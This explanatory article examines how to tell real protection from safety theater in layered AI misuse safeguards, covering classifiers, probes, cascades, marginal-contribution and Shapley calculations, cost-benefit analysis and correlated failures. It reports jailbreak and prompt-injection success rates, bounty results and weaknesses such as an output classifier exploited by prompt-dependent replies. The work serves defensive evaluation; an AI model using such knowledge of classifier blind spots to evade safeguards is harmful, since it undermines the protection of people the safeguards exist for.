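# Telling real protection from safety theater in layered AI safeguards

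## Layered AI safeguards and what safety theater means

AI safeguards are measures meant to keep people from using an AI model to do harm, or to keep the model from doing harm through its own errors. Large developers rarely rely on just one. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen its inputs and outputs, search the records afterwards, and close the accounts of people who abuse the service. Each measure is a layer, and all the layers, in the order and with the settings the developer actually uses, form a stack. A stack is useful because one layer often catches what another misses. Safety theater is a measure that looks protective but stops little or nothing that the other layers would miss.

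The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, groups technical safeguards by stage. Some make the model safer, for instance by filtering dangerous material out of its training data or by training it to refuse. Others monitor and control the model while people use it. Watermarks and similar tools help investigators trace AI-generated material once it is circulating.

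### One harmful request, layer by layer

Suppose a user wants detailed help making a chemical weapon and asks for it using a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards.

The earliest safeguard, refusal training, takes place before the user signs up. The developer has people rate the model's answers, constructs attacks on the model, and adjusts it until it declines requests like this one. This layer runs no separate check when the request arrives, so any refusal is written by the model itself. The model can draw on the whole conversation, but it is also what the jailbreak targets. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) judge in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that current training methods are not robust enough to be the only safeguard.

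An input classifier is a separate model, usually a smaller one, that scores a prompt for harmfulness before the main model responds. The system blocks any prompt that scores above a set threshold. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained such a classifier on synthetic examples generated from a written "constitution" of harmful and permissible content. They can rewrite the constitution and retrain the classifier when a new threat appears. Because an input classifier can't check the main model's answer, a harmful request can pass if its wording is innocent enough.

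While the model processes the prompt and composes its reply, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token, or word fragment. A linear probe multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds up the results to give a running score for how harmful the exchange looks. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. Their probe runs throughout the reply. Kramár and colleagues studied probes that cover only the prompt, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In their study, probes trained on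 short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers changed the design.

An output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. In Anthropic's 2025 system, it read the reply without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this by obtaining replies whose meaning was clear only alongside the prompt. Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together.

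All of this takes seconds, and if the answer gets through, no later layer can take it back. Staff or automated tools can later review stored conversations and find a pattern across many sessions, even where no single message looked alarming. This matters because, as Bengio and colleagues note, users sometimes get harmful material by breaking a task into small, innocuous steps. If the review finds misuse, the developer can ban the account. A ban protects against the user's next request only for as long as the user can't easily open another account, which is one reason some developers also vet their customers.

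Leading developers describe stacks roughly like this. In September 2026, OpenAI described how it was preparing its Astra model for release, listing trained refusals, system-level classifiers, offline detection and the disruption of threats. It had already added classifiers that work on activations for GPT-5.6. For its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring alongside its classifiers. Bengio and colleagues find that developers across the industry increasingly combine a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and other monitors. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and several of the industry's frameworks refer to layering as a principle.

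### Defense in depth and the multiplication argument

Layered safeguards follow the principle of defense in depth, which Bengio and colleagues define as "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", arranged so that if one fails, the others still work. They compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, and to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which stops every infection. Developers make the same argument for their own products. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 in 2026, it acknowledged that no single mechanism was a perfect defense but said that the mechanisms "when combined make the model very difficult to misuse".

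Suppose two layers each have a miss rate of 10%, meaning that each lets through 10% of harmful attempts. Of 1,000 attempts, the first layer lets through 100. The second stops 90 of those, leaving 10, so the combined miss rate is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. A third layer of the same quality would reduce it to 0.1%. Layering is appealing because nobody has to build an excellent safeguard if several fair ones together work as well.

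Multiplying the layers' miss rates works only where every layer examines every attempt and any one of them can block it. To save money, developers often use a cascade instead, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that needs more. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on live traffic, a probe monitors all exchanges and escalates about 5.5% of them. A harmful exchange that scores low on the probe never reaches the second classifier. If a system blocks an exchange only when both stages flag it, and each stage independently misses 10%, the pair misses 19%, which is worse than either alone. Multiplying the two miss rates would wrongly give 1%. There are good engineering reasons for the design, and developers can set the first threshold low enough that few harmful exchanges get past it.

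Even when the layers are connected correctly, the 1% miss rate assumes that they fail independently. The second layer would have to catch the same share of the attempts the first layer missed as it does of harmful attempts in general. But the missed attempts were hard for the first classifier to recognize, and whatever made them hard may well make them hard for the next. If the second layer misses half of those 100 attempts, the pair's miss rate is 5%. If it misses all of them, the rate stays at 10% and the second layer adds nothing, although it would still catch 90% of harmful attempts when tested alone. How much the layers overlap also depends on how developers build them. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on jailbreak attempts and found that two classifiers built from language models agreed with each other more closely than a probe agreed with one of those classifiers. Bengio and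 colleagues include "independent" in their definition of defense in depth, but stacking layers does not make them independent, so someone has to check whether they are.

The other assumption is that the attacker does not adapt. A miss rate is an average over a fixed set of attempts, and real attackers can try things outside that set. Even blind repetition against a stack that lets through 1% of attempts succeeds about 10% of the time within ten tries and 63% of the time within a hundred. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better than that. Once an attacker has found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, most of their further requests get through and the 1% figure no longer applies. Log review and account bans help here because they can make a hundred tries harder to carry out.

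Published attack results support this worry. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* that the success rate of prompt injection, the use of specially designed inputs to circumvent safeguards, had been falling slightly, but that attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. The latest edition, from February 2026, also finds that resistance to attacks has improved but that the success rate remains high. If the tries were independent, a safeguard that stopped 93% of them would still fail against about half of the attackers who made ten. The figures come from the developers, cover particular models shortly after release, and don't measure how much a log review or a ban would have added.

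### Schneier's security theater

The idea of a measure that only looks protective is older than AI safeguards. Bruce Schneier, a computer security specialist, coined the term "security theater" in the book *Beyond Fear* (2003) for measures that make people feel more secure while doing little or nothing to make them so. His later definitions differ. *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) defines it by purpose, as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure", while a passage quoted in Mother Jones (2009) defines it by effect, as measures that make people feel safer "without doing anything to actually improve their security". His example was the guard in an office lobby who looks at photo IDs, a check whose security value nobody had ever explained.

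Safety theater in AI is better defined by a safeguard's effect than by its purpose. Hardly any team sets out to build a useless classifier, so if purpose is the test, almost nothing will count as theater. If effect is the test, even a sincere, hard-working team can produce theater. Outsiders can also measure a safeguard's effect.

Both wordings depend on separating two senses of "security", the feeling and the reality. Schneier (2008) wrote in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* that people can feel secure when they are not, and can be secure without feeling it. The reality depends on how likely the various risks are and how much each countermeasure reduces them. The feeling is a psychological reaction to the risks and countermeasures.

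Schneier came to think that feeling secure has some value of its own. The 2007 essay starts from a maternity ward where newborns wore electronic ankle tags to prevent abduction. The United States had recorded about 233 such abductions in 22 years, with some 4 million births a year, so the risk was roughly 1 in 375,000. Schneier thought the tags were mainly there to calm parents, and that this was fine, because parents were more frightened than the facts warranted and a cheap tag brought their sense of security closer to reality. Schneier made a similar case for tamper-resistant drug packaging, which a determined poisoner can defeat with a syringe, and discussed it in a later talk described in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*. Schneier still regarded most security theater as a bad trade-off, and warned that too much of it makes people feel safer than they are.

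The concession probably justifies little safety theater in AI. Reassurance is harmless in the maternity ward because people had counted abductions and found very few. No such count exists for AI misuse, and Bengio and colleagues list how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging risks among the open gaps in the evidence. The audience is also different. A regulator or release committee reassured by a safeguard may approve a more dangerous model, which would raise the risk.

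### When an AI layer is theater

Whether a layer is safety theater depends on the stated threat, the other layers already in place, and what the developer claims for the layer.

How much protection a safeguard adds depends on the threat and on the layers around it. Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers to recognize requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These classifiers do little against someone writing malware, and nobody claimed they would do more. Overlap between layers matters too. A classifier that stops 90% of attacks adds nothing to a stack that already stops those same attacks, but it becomes valuable again if the developer switches off one of the overlapping layers.

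One of Cunningham and colleagues' intermediate systems, a cascade of two classifiers, shows how the distinction between real protection and safety theater can depend on what a developer claims. Participants in a bounty program attacked the system with 569,000 queries, but none found a single jailbreak that drew answers to all eight target questions at a level of detail similar to an unguarded model's. Expert attackers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer who claimed only that bounty participants could not fully break the system would be describing real protection, but selling the same classifiers as having no universal jailbreak would be safety theater, because that claim is false.

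A weak layer is not necessarily theater, and it can be worth having. Kramár and colleagues make only modest claims for their techniques, stating openly that they do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Yet when a probe settled the clear cases and fewer than 10% of prompts went to a language model, the combination missed fewer harmful prompts than the language model did alone, at a fraction of the cost. Weak layers can also make a successful attack less useful, because the jailbreaks that evade classifiers can degrade the model's answers. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one such jailbreak and to 32.3% with another.

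If a layer hasn't been tested, we don't know whether it is real protection or theater. Many layers are probably in this category. Bengio and colleagues name the limited evidence on how well safeguards work in real use as a key challenge for policymakers, and add that developers vary widely in how much they disclose. Missing evidence doesn't prove that a layer is theater, but the developer can't yet justify counting it as protection.

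Some layers are meant for a different threat. The Swiss cheese diagram in the November 2025 update has a slice for monitoring after deployment, and the update's text gives watermarking as an example. A watermark may help trace a faked video, but it does not stop a user from reading instructions for a weapon. Watermarking becomes theater only if someone counts it as protection against that user.

How strict a safeguard looks is a poor guide to how well it protects. Ordinary users notice false refusals, the legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks, so a system that blocks many of them looks strict. Developers sometimes accept false refusals for a practical reason. Anthropic, for example, started Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier so that it could release the model while it worked on a more precise one. But a system can refuse fewer requests without protecting less. Cunningham and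 colleagues' final system refused 0.050% of production traffic, against 0.073% for the older design, and testers also found serious jailbreaks in it less often, one in about 198,000 attempts compared with 13 in 695,000. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about four in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one is encouraging but not decisive.

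## Defining what one more safeguard adds

Before measuring what a safeguard adds, a developer has to specify who the attacker is, which harm counts, which other layers are in place, and what unit to measure in. A different choice on any of these can make a valuable safeguard look worthless, or the reverse.

### Choices to make before testing

Choosing an attacker to test against means choosing a skill level, a budget, a number of attempts and the kinds of input available. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested input classifiers. One text-only classifier blocked all 100 harmful requests in a set when they arrived as text, but none when they arrived as images, which it cannot process. A developer who tested it on these requests only as text would record a perfect block rate.

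An evaluator can also give a defense too much help by showing it information it would not have in deployment. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues disguised the harmful requests. The same guard blocked 28 to 30 out of 100 when it read the disguised requests an attacker would send, but 98 when it read the originals. For a different kind of defense, correcting this mistake reduced the largest measured benefit from 63 percentage points to a statistically insignificant 3. The mistake occurred because the evaluation code had only one field for the prompt and so could not separate the attacker's text from the benchmark's original.

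The definition of harm can change the result just as much. Anthropic ran a bounty program against a prototype of its 2025 Constitutional Classifiers. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, none of the 113 reports answered all ten target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level, but none answered more than five with as much detail as the unguarded model. Four reports answered the hardest question at the half-detail level, and more than 30 answered the easiest. A developer can reasonably worry most about jailbreaks that answer every question if the weapon takes many steps to make. The same results would look much worse if one good answer were enough to do the damage.

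The other layers include the model's own refusal training, which is easy to overlook because it isn't a separate component. Zhang and colleagues put a guard that reads both text and images in front of two models and attacked them with image inputs. Without the guard, one model already refused nearly all the attacks, so adding it lowered attack success only from 6% to 0%. The other model complied with most of them, and the same guard lowered attack success from 60% to 2%.

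Whether a safeguard reduces or increases attack success can depend on the other layers. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents that operate simulated control rooms, compared results with a full set of guardrails on and off, keeping the other defenses the same. The guardrails cut attack success by 16.7 points when the agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini but raised it by 9.8 points when they ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. A plausible explanation is that the guardrails react to structured output such as action requests, while the Claude agents put more of their harmful turns into ordinary prose.

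Attack success rate is the usual measure of what a safeguard adds, but it is better suited to layers that block attacks than to layers that work in other ways. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, notes that a layer with little chance of stopping an attack may still delay it, alert the defenders or use up the attacker's resources. For example, a log review that leads to a ban an hour after a successful jailbreak doesn't lower the success rate for that first request, though it might prevent the next fifty. The developer can see this value only by measuring how quickly attacks are detected or how many resources a complete attack takes. OscarD also notes that a sufficiently capable attacker may get through any number of weak layers with very little extra effort, so a delay measured on amateurs may not apply to a state attacker.

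Which system looks stronger can depend on the unit of measurement. Cunningham and colleagues compared a single exchange classifier with a cascade of two. Testers found serious flaws at almost the same rate in both, about 0.009 per thousand attempts. But they needed less time to find one in the cascade, 33 hours on average, so the cascade is weaker when measured by attackers' time. Expected harm, the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity, is the unit to use when deciding whether a safeguard is worth adding, but it is also the hardest to estimate.

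### Marginal contribution

The residual is the attack success rate that remains with the whole stack in place. A layer's marginal contribution is how much it lowers that residual:

marginal contribution = residual without the layer − residual with the layer

If 9% of attempts succeed without a layer and 3.6% succeed with it, the layer adds 5.4 percentage points of protection. This figure can't be interpreted without a list of the other layers. It can also be negative, as it was for the guardrails in front of the Claude agents.

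The number of requests a safeguard blocks can overstate how much protection it adds. The text-only guard blocked all 100 typed requests, but the model gave harmful answers to only 3% of them with no guard at all. The guard therefore added at most 3 percentage points of protection, since the other 97 requests would have failed anyway.

A hypothetical system has three safeguard layers, A, B and C, and receives 1,000 harmful attempts that would all succeed without them. Each layer examines every attempt and can block it on its own.

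| Layers in place | Attempts missed |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| A | 100 |
| B | 100 |
| C | 400 |
| A and B | 90 |
| A and C | 40 |
| B and C | 40 |
| A, B and C | 36 |

Leave-one-out testing means removing each layer in turn from the full stack and counting the extra misses. Removing A raises misses from 36 to 40, so A adds only 4 catches, as does B. Removing C raises misses from 36 to 90, so C adds 54. On this evidence, A and B look like theater and C looks indispensable, even though C has by far the worst solo score.

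If the developer acts on the result and removes both A and B, misses rise from 36 to 400. That is a loss of 364 catches, although the two separate tests suggested a loss of 8. A and B miss nearly the same attempts (90 of the 100 that get past A also get past B), so each looks useless while the other is in place. The leave-one-out result justifies removing only one of them. The developer then has to test again, because with A gone, B's marginal contribution is 360 catches.

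The developer can see some of this overlap by recording proportions as well as counts. C is a mediocre classifier, but its errors are unrelated to those of the other layers. It lets through 40% of whatever reaches it, whether it runs alone (400 of 1,000), behind A (40 of 100), or behind A and B (36 of 90). Its catches fall from 600 to 54 only because the other layers leave it less to catch. A is a good classifier that lets through only 10% when it runs alone, but B makes it almost redundant, since A lets through 90% of what gets past B.

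### Averaging over every order

A's contribution is 900 catches if the developer adds it first and 4 if the developer adds it last. One way to avoid choosing an order is to average the contribution over all possible orders. The result is the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) applies the same calculation to attacks instead of safeguards, to estimate how much each type of jailbreak contributes when a developer builds defenses from a collection of them.

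Three layers have six possible orders. A comes first in two of them and catches 900 each time. In one order it follows B alone and adds 10 catches, and in another it follows C alone and adds 360. In the remaining two it comes last and adds 4 each time. A's average contribution is (900 + 900 + 10 + 360 + 4 + 4) ÷ 6, or 363. The same calculation for C gives (600 + 600 + 60 + 60 + 54 + 54) ÷ 6, or 238.

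| Layer | Missed when alone | Catches lost if removed from the full stack | Shapley value, in catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 4 | 363 |
| B | 100 | 4 | 363 |
| C | 400 | 54 | 238 |

The Shapley values add up to 964, the number the full stack catches, while the leave-one-out figures add up to only 62. Shapley values are therefore a reasonable way to divide credit, for instance among the teams that maintain the layers. They also correct the impression that A and B do nothing.

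Shapley values are a bad guide to which layers to remove. If the developer can keep only two layers, the two with the highest values, A and B, miss 90 attempts together, while either of them with C misses 40. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* likewise treats ranking the items and choosing a subset within a budget as separate problems. A's value of 363 also doesn't predict the effect of switching A off. With B and C still running, the system would miss only 4 more attempts. The Shapley value is an average that gives a third of its weight to the case where the layer works alone, and perhaps nobody would ever run the system that way.

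Testing every combination of layers is also difficult because the number of combinations doubles with each added layer, from 8 with three layers to 1,024 with ten. If the set of attempts is fixed, a developer can record each layer's result separately and work out most of the combinations afterwards. If attackers adapt, each combination needs a fresh attack. As a compromise, the developer can run the leave-one-out tests, then also test the stack with groups of layers removed together when they share training data, a base model or a type of input.

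### What "without the layer" means

A tester who removes a layer from a cascade must also decide what happens to the cases that layer would have handled. The system could pass them all or block them all.

In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) measured the effect of deleting one safeguard from BARBICAN, a gateway their group built to screen AI agents' calls to outside tools. Its early stages settle clear cases and send borderline ones to a neural classifier called the arbitrator. BARBICAN blocks anything still unresolved after that. On a benchmark of 25,000 prompts, deleting the arbitrator changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on how they defined deletion.

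They then tried substitution, overwriting the arbitrator's verdict with a constant but leaving the arbitrator and all the routing around it in place. This showed that its verdicts could change at most 152 decisions, because the gateway's rules could block an input even when the arbitrator judged it benign. In the recorded run, the gateway blocked 1,330 of the 1,342 inputs that the arbitrator judged benign. All 152 inputs that a benign verdict could release were attacks, so on this benchmark an arbitrator that always answered "malicious" would have done at least as well. Repairing a fault in the classifier or replacing it with a much stronger one barely changed the results, because its position in the gateway limited its effect.

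Deleting a stage is the right test for deciding whether to retire it, provided the tester says what will happen to its traffic. Replacing the stage's judgment with a constant is a better test of whether that judgment affects anything. Published results rarely let a reader tell whether it does. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined 19 layered defenses against prompt injection and found that 16 measured contributions by removing or isolating components. Only one fully stated what deletion did with a stage's inputs, and none had tried a constant.

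### Whether the contribution is worth its cost

A layer can add real protection and still be a poor use of money. Mark Stewart, an engineer, and John Mueller, a political scientist, have spent years on this problem in aviation security, where the US Transportation Security Administration lists 21 layers. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, use a break-even test. A measure pays if

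attack probability × loss × risk reduction > cost

Attack probability is the yearly rate of attacks that would succeed if there were no security, and risk reduction is how much the measure adds to the protection already in place. Since nobody knows the attack probability, Stewart and Mueller solve for it. They divide the measure's cost by the product of the loss and the risk reduction, which gives the lowest attack rate at which the measure is worth its cost. Decision-makers can then judge whether attacks are at least that frequent.

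Stewart and Mueller's best-known comparison is between hardened cockpit doors and air marshals, the armed officers who travel on some flights. Their 2008 report, *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, compares the cost per life saved with a regulatory norm of $1 million to $10 million.

| | Hardened cockpit doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $40 million | $900 million |
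| Risk reduction | 16.67% | 1.67% |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |
| Risk reduction needed to meet the $10 million norm | 1.33% | 30% |

These figures rest on some bold assumptions. Stewart and Mueller supposed that without the new measures an attack like that of September 11, 2001 would happen once a decade, killing 300 people a year on average, and that security before boarding would stop half of these attacks. They divided the other half equally among the doors, the marshals, and resistance by passengers and crew, giving 16.67% each, then cut the marshals' share by 90% because marshals would be on about one flight in ten. The equal split shares credit, like a Shapley value, and doesn't measure marginal contributions. But the conclusion hardly depends on the split, because marshals would cost $30 million per life saved even if they were the only measure that worked.

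In their 2013 paper, Stewart and Mueller estimate marginal contributions properly, though still from assumed inputs. They took the doors to be 75% effective, gave low figures to the other layers and multiplied the miss rates together as if the layers were independent. They calculated that existing security foiled 93% of hijackings before they added any of the three measures they were assessing. A secondary barrier, which protects the cockpit while its door is open, added 5 percentage points for $13.5 million a year. If an attack causes a $50 billion loss, the barrier pays for itself if there would otherwise be more than one successful attack every 200 years. Marshals, who by then cost $1.2 billion a year, would need 2.4 attacks a year. That threshold favors the marshals, because Stewart and Mueller rounded their contribution up from 0.6 points to 1, and at 0.6 they would need four. With the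 2008 costs and risk reductions, the same formula and loss give a threshold of about one attack in 200 years for the doors and about one a year for the marshals.

Critics object that attack probabilities are guesses. Stewart and Mueller cite Cox, and Brown and Cox, as skeptics of applying probabilistic risk assessment to terrorism, where an intelligent adversary adapts to the defenses. Stewart and Mueller reply that many terrorists plan badly and learn slowly, and that their choice of target often looks close to random from outside. RAND, a research organization, judged the available data and methods inadequate for an ordinary cost-benefit analysis of a US rule on border documents, and it too used break-even analysis.

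Break-even analysis still relies on a guess about the attack rate, but leaves it to the end, where everyone can see it. That is enough when the threshold is extreme. We can doubt that there would be 2.4 successful attacks a year without a good estimate of the hijacking rate. In closer cases, the guess decides the outcome. Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, assumed a 15% chance per year of an undeterred bombing attempt. They counted two attempts in 16 years, neither on a flight that left from the United States, and rounded up. They also mention a historical rate of 3.3%, based on one suspected case in 30 years. At 15%, sniffer dogs return 44 cents of benefit per dollar and pass, because they accept anything above 33 cents. At 3.3%, the dogs would return about 10 cents and fail. Air marshals fail at both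 rates, returning 2 cents at the higher one.

The risk reductions in that paper come from leave-one-out calculations, which understate the layers' combined effect. The model's 18 layers together stop 93.1% of bombings, but removing any one of them lowers that rate by between 0.07 and 6.9 percentage points, and these individual losses add up to only about 23 points, even though the model treats the layers as independent. Independence does keep the method from being badly wrong, however. Removing every layer that the paper rates as not cost-effective, including checkpoint screening, would lower the rate in the model by about 5.5 points, close to the 4.8 points from adding up those layers' individual losses.

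Stewart and Mueller defend the independence assumption by pointing out that a dog's performance doesn't depend on whether a marshal is on board, and that doubling or halving the layers' success rates changes the total very little. But changing the rates doesn't test whether several layers fail on the same attack. Their insider scenario comes closer to testing that. If an airport employee smuggles the bomb past the checkpoint, five layers fail together, and the attacker's odds of success rise from one in 15 to nearly one in nine.

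A break-even test applied to one layer at a time can give the wrong answer when layers overlap as much as A and B. Suppose each of the three layers in the worked example costs $10 million a year and a successful attack would do $10 billion of damage. C lowers the residual by 5.4 points, so it pays for itself if serious attempts come more often than once every 54 years. A and B each lower it by 0.4 points, so each pays for itself only if attempts come more often than once every four years. A regulator who expects an attempt every 20 years would drop both. Yet together A and B lower the residual by 36.4 points for $20 million a year, which pays for itself if attempts come more often than once every 182 years.

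The probability of an attack is even harder to estimate for AI safeguards than for hijackings, because nobody has a reliable count of serious attempts. The formula also counts every blocked attack as harm avoided, though some attackers will move to another target or get similar help from another tool. A safeguard's drawbacks are easier to estimate, because a developer can measure how much computing power it uses and how many legitimate requests it refuses.

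### Constitutional Classifiers, with and without

Anthropic published the three figures that this calculation needs from the developer. *Constitutional Classifiers* compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected only by its refusal training with the same model behind input and output classifiers. The test used automated jailbreak attempts aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons, some using techniques absent from the classifiers' training. With the classifiers, attack success fell from 86% to under 5%. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and computing cost rose by 23.7%.

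Together, the two classifiers therefore add more than 81 points on top of refusal training. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for people asking innocent questions about chemistry than the average suggests.

Another test in *Constitutional Classifiers* used prompts from the bounty program and added the layers one at a time.

| Safeguards in place | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
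| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Here the classifiers add only 13.5 points, because most of these prompts failed even against a model with no safety training. According to the paper, testers had reworded the questions so heavily that they changed the meaning. The two tests agree much better when measured in proportion, since the classifiers removed about 96% of the remaining successes in this test and at least 94% in the other. The table also shows the safeguards added in only one order. The output classifier adds 1.5 points because it comes last, and it might well have added most of the 13.5 if Anthropic had put it before the input classifier.

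In the bounty program, about 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it unusable as a product. The version that added 0.38 percentage points of refusals had faced only automated tests, so the two results describe different systems. The bounty program also exposed a deployment error that a test of the classifiers alone would have missed. The error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the text.

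The 2026 successor takes far less computation to run. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, setting the computation used by their version of the older design at 100.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious flaws found per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
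| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and its one serious flaw took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look much larger than it does in their own table. The system saves a lot of computation however the results are interpreted.

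These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't isolate what each part adds. The systems guarded different Claude models, and the bounty terms and questions also changed. The cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier, but a newer second-stage model alone accounted for a factor of 3.

One experiment in the 2026 paper comes close to measuring a marginal contribution. Using about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers, Cunningham and colleagues paired a small language-model classifier with either a linear probe or another language-model classifier about a third of its size. Adding the second classifier helped modestly, while adding the probe cut attack success substantially. The researchers chose each pair's weighting on the same data they used to score it, which slightly inflates both results, though equal weighting worked nearly as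 well for the probe. The probe's advantage came partly from performing better alone than the smaller classifier did, and the rest probably came from its smaller overlap with the first classifier.

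## Measuring whether safeguards fail together

To measure how much two layers' failures overlap, a tester runs both layers on the same harmful attempts and counts those that get past both. Even layers that fail independently miss a few of the same attempts by chance, so the tester checks how far the count exceeds what independent failures would produce.

### The joint-miss formula

If two layers have miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share of attempts that both miss is

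joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The multiplication argument gives the product p₁p₂, and the rest of the formula corrects it for overlap. Phi (φ) is the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes, here whether each layer missed the attempt. It is zero if the layers share as many misses as expected by chance, positive if they share more, and negative if fewer. Multiplying φ by the square root converts it into a share of attempts.

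The formula works for any two layers, because φ is by definition the gap between their joint miss rate and the product of their separate miss rates, divided by that square root. But φ and the miss rates must all come from the same attempts, so a φ from one benchmark can't correct miss rates from another.

For two layers that each miss 10% of attempts, the square root is 0.09. They jointly miss 1% of attempts if φ is 0, and 4.6% (0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09) if φ is 0.4. In the earlier three-layer example, A and B each missed 100 of 1,000 attempts and shared 90 of those misses, so their φ is 0.89. A and C shared 40 misses, exactly the number expected by chance, so their φ is 0.

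Correlation matters more when each layer rarely misses. If each layer misses only 1%, the joint miss rate is 0.01% with φ at 0 and about 0.41% with φ at 0.4, which is about 41 times as high. Cutting both layers' miss rates from 10% to 1% lowers the joint rate only about elevenfold if φ stays at 0.4, compared with a hundredfold if φ is 0.

A low φ can also be misleading when the layers differ greatly in quality. Suppose one layer misses 1% of attempts and another misses 50%, and everything that gets past the better layer also gets past the worse one. The worse layer adds no protection, yet φ is only 0.10, the highest value possible with those miss rates. If p₁ is the smaller miss rate and p₂ the larger, the maximum φ is √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))), and a tester should report it alongside the measured φ.

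### Common causes and the beta factor

Engineers who build physical safety systems have worried for decades about shared failures, especially common-cause failures, in which one event disables several protections at once. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) gives the example of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where a tsunami knocked out emergency generators and several backup batteries together. For AI safeguards, the equivalent might be an outage that takes down every classifier, or a file format that none of them can read.

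Reliability engineers describe this risk with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which adapts the idea to audits of AI agents, explains that safety engineers estimate beta with a structured checklist. They can reduce it by giving two protections different technologies, signal paths or power sources.

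Common causes can account for most joint failures even when beta is small, as *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) points out about protective barriers at the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose a common cause defeats two barriers at once 0.1% of the time, and otherwise each fails independently 1% of the time. Both fail about 0.11% of the time, compared with 0.01% without the common cause. The common cause accounts for only 9% of each barrier's failures, so beta is 0.09, but it accounts for 91% of the joint failures.

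Beta and φ often give similar answers. Two layers that each miss 10%, with a beta of 0.4, jointly miss about 4.4%, close to the 4.6% for a φ of 0.4. An engineer can estimate beta from a design before anything has failed because it separates failures by cause, while φ counts shared failures whatever their cause and so requires test results. Beta also can't be negative, so it can't describe two layers that fail together less often than they would by chance.

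For classifiers, φ is usually the more useful of the two measures, because two classifiers can miss the same prompt even when no outage or shared component caused it.

### Why separately built systems fail together

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s. Some hoped to make critical programs more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams each write their own version of a program, and a computer runs every version and uses the majority answer. The expected gain depended on the versions failing independently.

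Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million test cases and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

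Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst got 99% of the cases right. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. Knight and Leveson found 1,255 such cases, ten times as many, including two in which eight programs failed. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. By chance, that pair would have shared less than one failure on average.

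Some students had made the same mistake. The program had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is zero or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot about 180 degrees. Even the student with the most experience of real-time programming wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

Knight and Leveson tested only one small problem. They concluded that a calculation assuming independence can overstate the versions' combined reliability, not that multiple versions are useless. They also suggested that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. Something similar could happen to AI classifiers if developers patch them all against the same published jailbreaks.

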